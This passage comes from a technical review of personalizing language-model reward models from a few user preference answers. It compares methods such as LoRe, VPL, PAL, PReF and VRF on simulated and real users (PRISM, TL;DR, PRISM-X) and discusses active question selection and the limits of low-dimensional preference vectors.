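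Real answers contain errors, so they make some weights less likely without ruling them out. Under Bradley–Terry, someone with weights (2, 1) is 55 times as likely to give these three answers as someone with the opposite weights, (−2, −1), but only 2.7 times as likely as someone with weights (1, 2). Three answers are enough to avoid mistaking the user's preferences for their opposite, but not to settle which of the two traits matters more.

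Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, ignore errors in users' answers to save questions. Their method treats each answer as certain and discards all weights that contradict it. If conflicting answers eliminate all the weights, it uses the best-fitting ones. It searches for the best reply in a fixed pool of 20 to 40, and stops when no other reply would score more than a small margin above its current choice under any of the remaining weights. A version that allows for errors has a proven guarantee but needs more questions.

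### Tests on simulated users

Two systems from 2024 are the usual baselines. Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, uses a network to convert a user's earlier answers into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL, by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, gives each user an ideal point, as Jamieson and Nowak did, but learns the positions of both the points and the replies. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes.

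Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL and PAL on PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users. They learned the base functions from 1,000 users with 45 answers each, then fitted 1,000 new users from nine answers each. When tastes were most diverse, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of the new users' choices, compared with 86.5% for both VPL and PAL and 86.4% for a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone.

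This simulation suits LoRe unusually well. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The users also never make mistakes, and they only compare the reply they score highest with the one they score lowest.

Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits such as a taste for long replies. Their method, PReF, scored 77% after five answers from a user and 85% after twenty. VPL started at 78% but stopped improving at 80%, and PAL reached 61%. The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and prediction scores in another. Fitting a separate model to each user took about 25 times as much data as PReF to do equally well.

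*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on PersonalLLM. Its method, VRF, estimates a range of plausible positions for each user instead of a single point, and the range narrows as the user answers more questions. When the base functions that matter for a user give conflicting predictions for a pair, VRF moves its prediction toward 50%. It predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, against 90.5% for the pooled model. In this rerun, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all did worse than the pooled model.

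### Tests on real people

Three studies used the same two datasets of human answers. TL;DR contains judgments of summaries by 40 annotators. In the first two studies, half of these annotators served as new users, with 50 answers each. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people and various chatbots, but Bose and colleagues had only about four answers for each new user. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

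| People | Study | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | Study's own 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 | – |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
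| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

In the second study, *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train the starting weights so that a single small adjustment, based on a few of a user's answers, predicts that user's other answers well. They also give extra influence to users whom the model serves badly. Their best result on PRISM is 65.2%, but it relies on reply features from a newer reward model, which the pooled model didn't have. When both use the same features, their method beats the pooled model by 0.7 points.

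LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is the outlier. Both later studies reran LoRe on PRISM and found it slightly worse than the pooled model. The best current estimate is therefore that knowing who the user is adds one or two percentage points on these datasets.

Part of the reason is that four answers contain very little information. If PRISM's participants were as inconsistent as the people who repeated their judgments after three days, each answer would supply at most 0.28 bits. Four answers would supply at most 1.1 bits, barely enough to tell two kinds of people apart, while fifteen would supply at most 4.2 bits, enough for about 18 kinds.

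Accuracy also varies widely between users, which the averages don't show. For the 10% of PRISM users it served worst, Cai and colleagues' method correctly predicted only 38% of choices, below the 50% expected by chance. Some of this is bad luck, because accuracy for a user with only a few test answers can easily fall below 50% even if the method works equally well for everyone.

#### Asking people about the finished system

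Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 15 pairs of replies so that PReF could fit their weights. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred replies adapted to those weights over GPT-4o's ordinary replies 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users, but it doesn't separate personal fit from changes that most people would like. A stronger test would also have shown each volunteer replies adapted to someone else.

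In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with a better control. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled answers. The third had the same kind of training plus a vector for each participant, built as a weighted combination of shared vectors. The fourth was given a written description of the participant in its instructions.

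After one reply from each model, people chose the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the one with written instructions 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement came from training on human preferences in general. The personalized model had already trained on these participants' earlier ratings, about 46 per person on average in the full dataset, so they weren't new users.

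Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users put the four models in almost the same overall order as real people did. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the same favorite as the person they imitated only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When shown the person's actual conversations, they did so 40% of the time. Simulated users can help compare systems overall, but they are weak evidence that a system has learned what one individual wants. Developers still depend on them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, evaluates a new method on three benchmarks that all use constructed preferences.

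### Choosing the next question

When people will answer only a few questions, it pays to choose them well. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, represent the user as a point $W$ in a space of items, as Jamieson and Nowak did, but allow for noisy answers from the start. After each answer the analyst updates a probability distribution over where the user might be. The next question is the one whose answer $Y$ is expected to reduce the uncertainty about $W$ the most. This reduction, called the information gain, is

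$$I(W;Y)=H(Y)-E\big[H(Y\,|\,W)\big],$$

where $H$ measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unsure the analyst is about the answer. The second is how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew exactly where the user was.

Suppose two kinds of user remain equally plausible. If both would choose A half the time, the answer doesn't help tell them apart, so the information gain is zero. If one kind would choose A 90% of the time and the other 10%, the analyst is just as unsure what the answer will be, but the gain is 0.53 bits. A good question is therefore one whose answer the analyst can't predict but the user would give consistently.

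Calculating this for every possible pair is slow, so Canal and colleagues also propose simpler rules. One rule picks a question that splits the current distribution in half, in the direction where the user's position is least certain. With simulated answers, these rules estimated users' positions more accurately than random questions and earlier methods did. Canal and colleagues also prove that with $d$ dimensions, any method needs at least about $d$ more answers to halve the typical error, or at least about six for a user with six weights.

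PReF uses a related rule. It finds the combination of weights that is most uncertain given the answers so far, then has the language model write two replies that differ along it. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) treats a new user as a mixture of earlier users and chooses the question expected to reveal the most about which of them the new user resembles.

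#### Active selection in RLHF

The evidence is more mixed when developers use active selection to train one model for everyone. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and compared pairs in which each item had a nearly even chance of winning, as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But they estimated a separate score for each item, which isn't possible for every reply a language model might write. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria for choosing experiments are poorly suited to preference questions, and report that their own selection rules need fewer labels on real preference datasets.

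*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection while training language models with online DPO, in which a judge keeps labeling the model's newest replies. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs across tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the language model's own replies already supply varied and relevant pairs, so choosing at random loses little.

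The clearest exception was Gemma 2B, a small model. In some runs on harmlessness, training on random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, and active selection prevented this.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters with AI judges. The rule chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO utility. The model already predicts the winner of those pairs with confidence, so the result may not apply to rules that choose pairs whose winner is uncertain. It still suggests that active selection helps more when estimating a few weights than when training a whole network.

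### Where a short vector fails

#### Preferences outside the learned dimensions

If no base function measures humor, the model can't learn that a user wants jokes, however many questions the user answers. If the funny replies happened to be short, the user's choices would raise the weight on brevity, and the system would start sending short, dull replies. *P-GenRM* (2026) criticizes personalized models for confining users to a limited set of fixed dimensions, and instead generates criteria for each user, such as nuance or philosophical engagement.

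LoRe and VRF require each user's weights to be positive and sum to one, so they can't represent someone who wants the opposite of what a base function rewards unless training has also produced a reversed version of that function.

A model with more dimensions can represent more unusual tastes but requires more answers to fit each user. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base functions. Cai and colleagues, using real annotators, found little benefit beyond two. That could mean that people differ in only a few ways, or that a few noisy answers per person aren't enough to detect other differences.

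#### Learning the dimensions in the first place

Ten questions are enough for a new user only because other people have already answered many more. One answer per person doesn't show how people differ, so the training data must link several answers from the same person. PReF also needs different people to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants rarely judged the same replies because they wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add answers from simulated users, so most of their PRISM results are for a partly simulated population.

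*PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more from a user's few answers. It fits a first model to the user's comparisons, uses that model to predict the user's choices on a shared pool of unlabeled replies, and trains on both the comparisons and the predictions. The predictions add no new information about the user, so training on them can reinforce the first model's errors.

#### Preferences that change

A fitted vector describes the user at the time of the answers, but the evidence on how quickly it goes out of date is fairly reassuring. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text, mostly in small ways. These were general statements, though, and people can keep the same principles while changing which replies they pick.

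Preferences also vary by task, as with the reader who wanted summaries to be more concise than creative writing. A fixed set of weights can handle this only if the base functions score brevity differently for the two kinds of prompt. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to context and to changes over time for future work.

### Asking the user to rank a few replies instead

A ranking can supply the same information as several pairs. In the example with two dimensions, suppose the user ranks four replies: short and friendly, short and formal, long and friendly, long and formal. Someone with $a>b>0$ puts them in that order. This gives all three constraints, and the user reads four replies instead of six. The ranking also compares the short, friendly reply with the long, formal one, which the three questions didn't. For this user the result was already implied, but for someone who likes brevity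 and dislikes friendliness, or the reverse, it shows which of the two matters more. The three questions can distinguish six groups of weights and the full ranking eight, so only eight of the 24 possible orders fit any pair of weights.

Pairs have the advantage that the developer can choose each one after seeing the user's previous answer, and can draw them from different prompts. None of these studies fitted a model to new users from both rankings and pairs to see which took less of the users' time.

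If a user only wants the best of four replies to one prompt, three comparisons are enough to find it, and no vector is needed. But the ranking doesn't help with the next prompt unless the developer also has base functions that connect the two prompts. A person's ranking is also not an exact record of what they want. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favorite only 69% of the time.

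A developer may not have to ask anything if the user has already written enough. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) selects replies using a profile of a user's past content, without any preference answers. On reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google, it matched VPL, which had labeled comparisons from each user. The test measured how closely the chosen text resembled the target text, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the chosen text.
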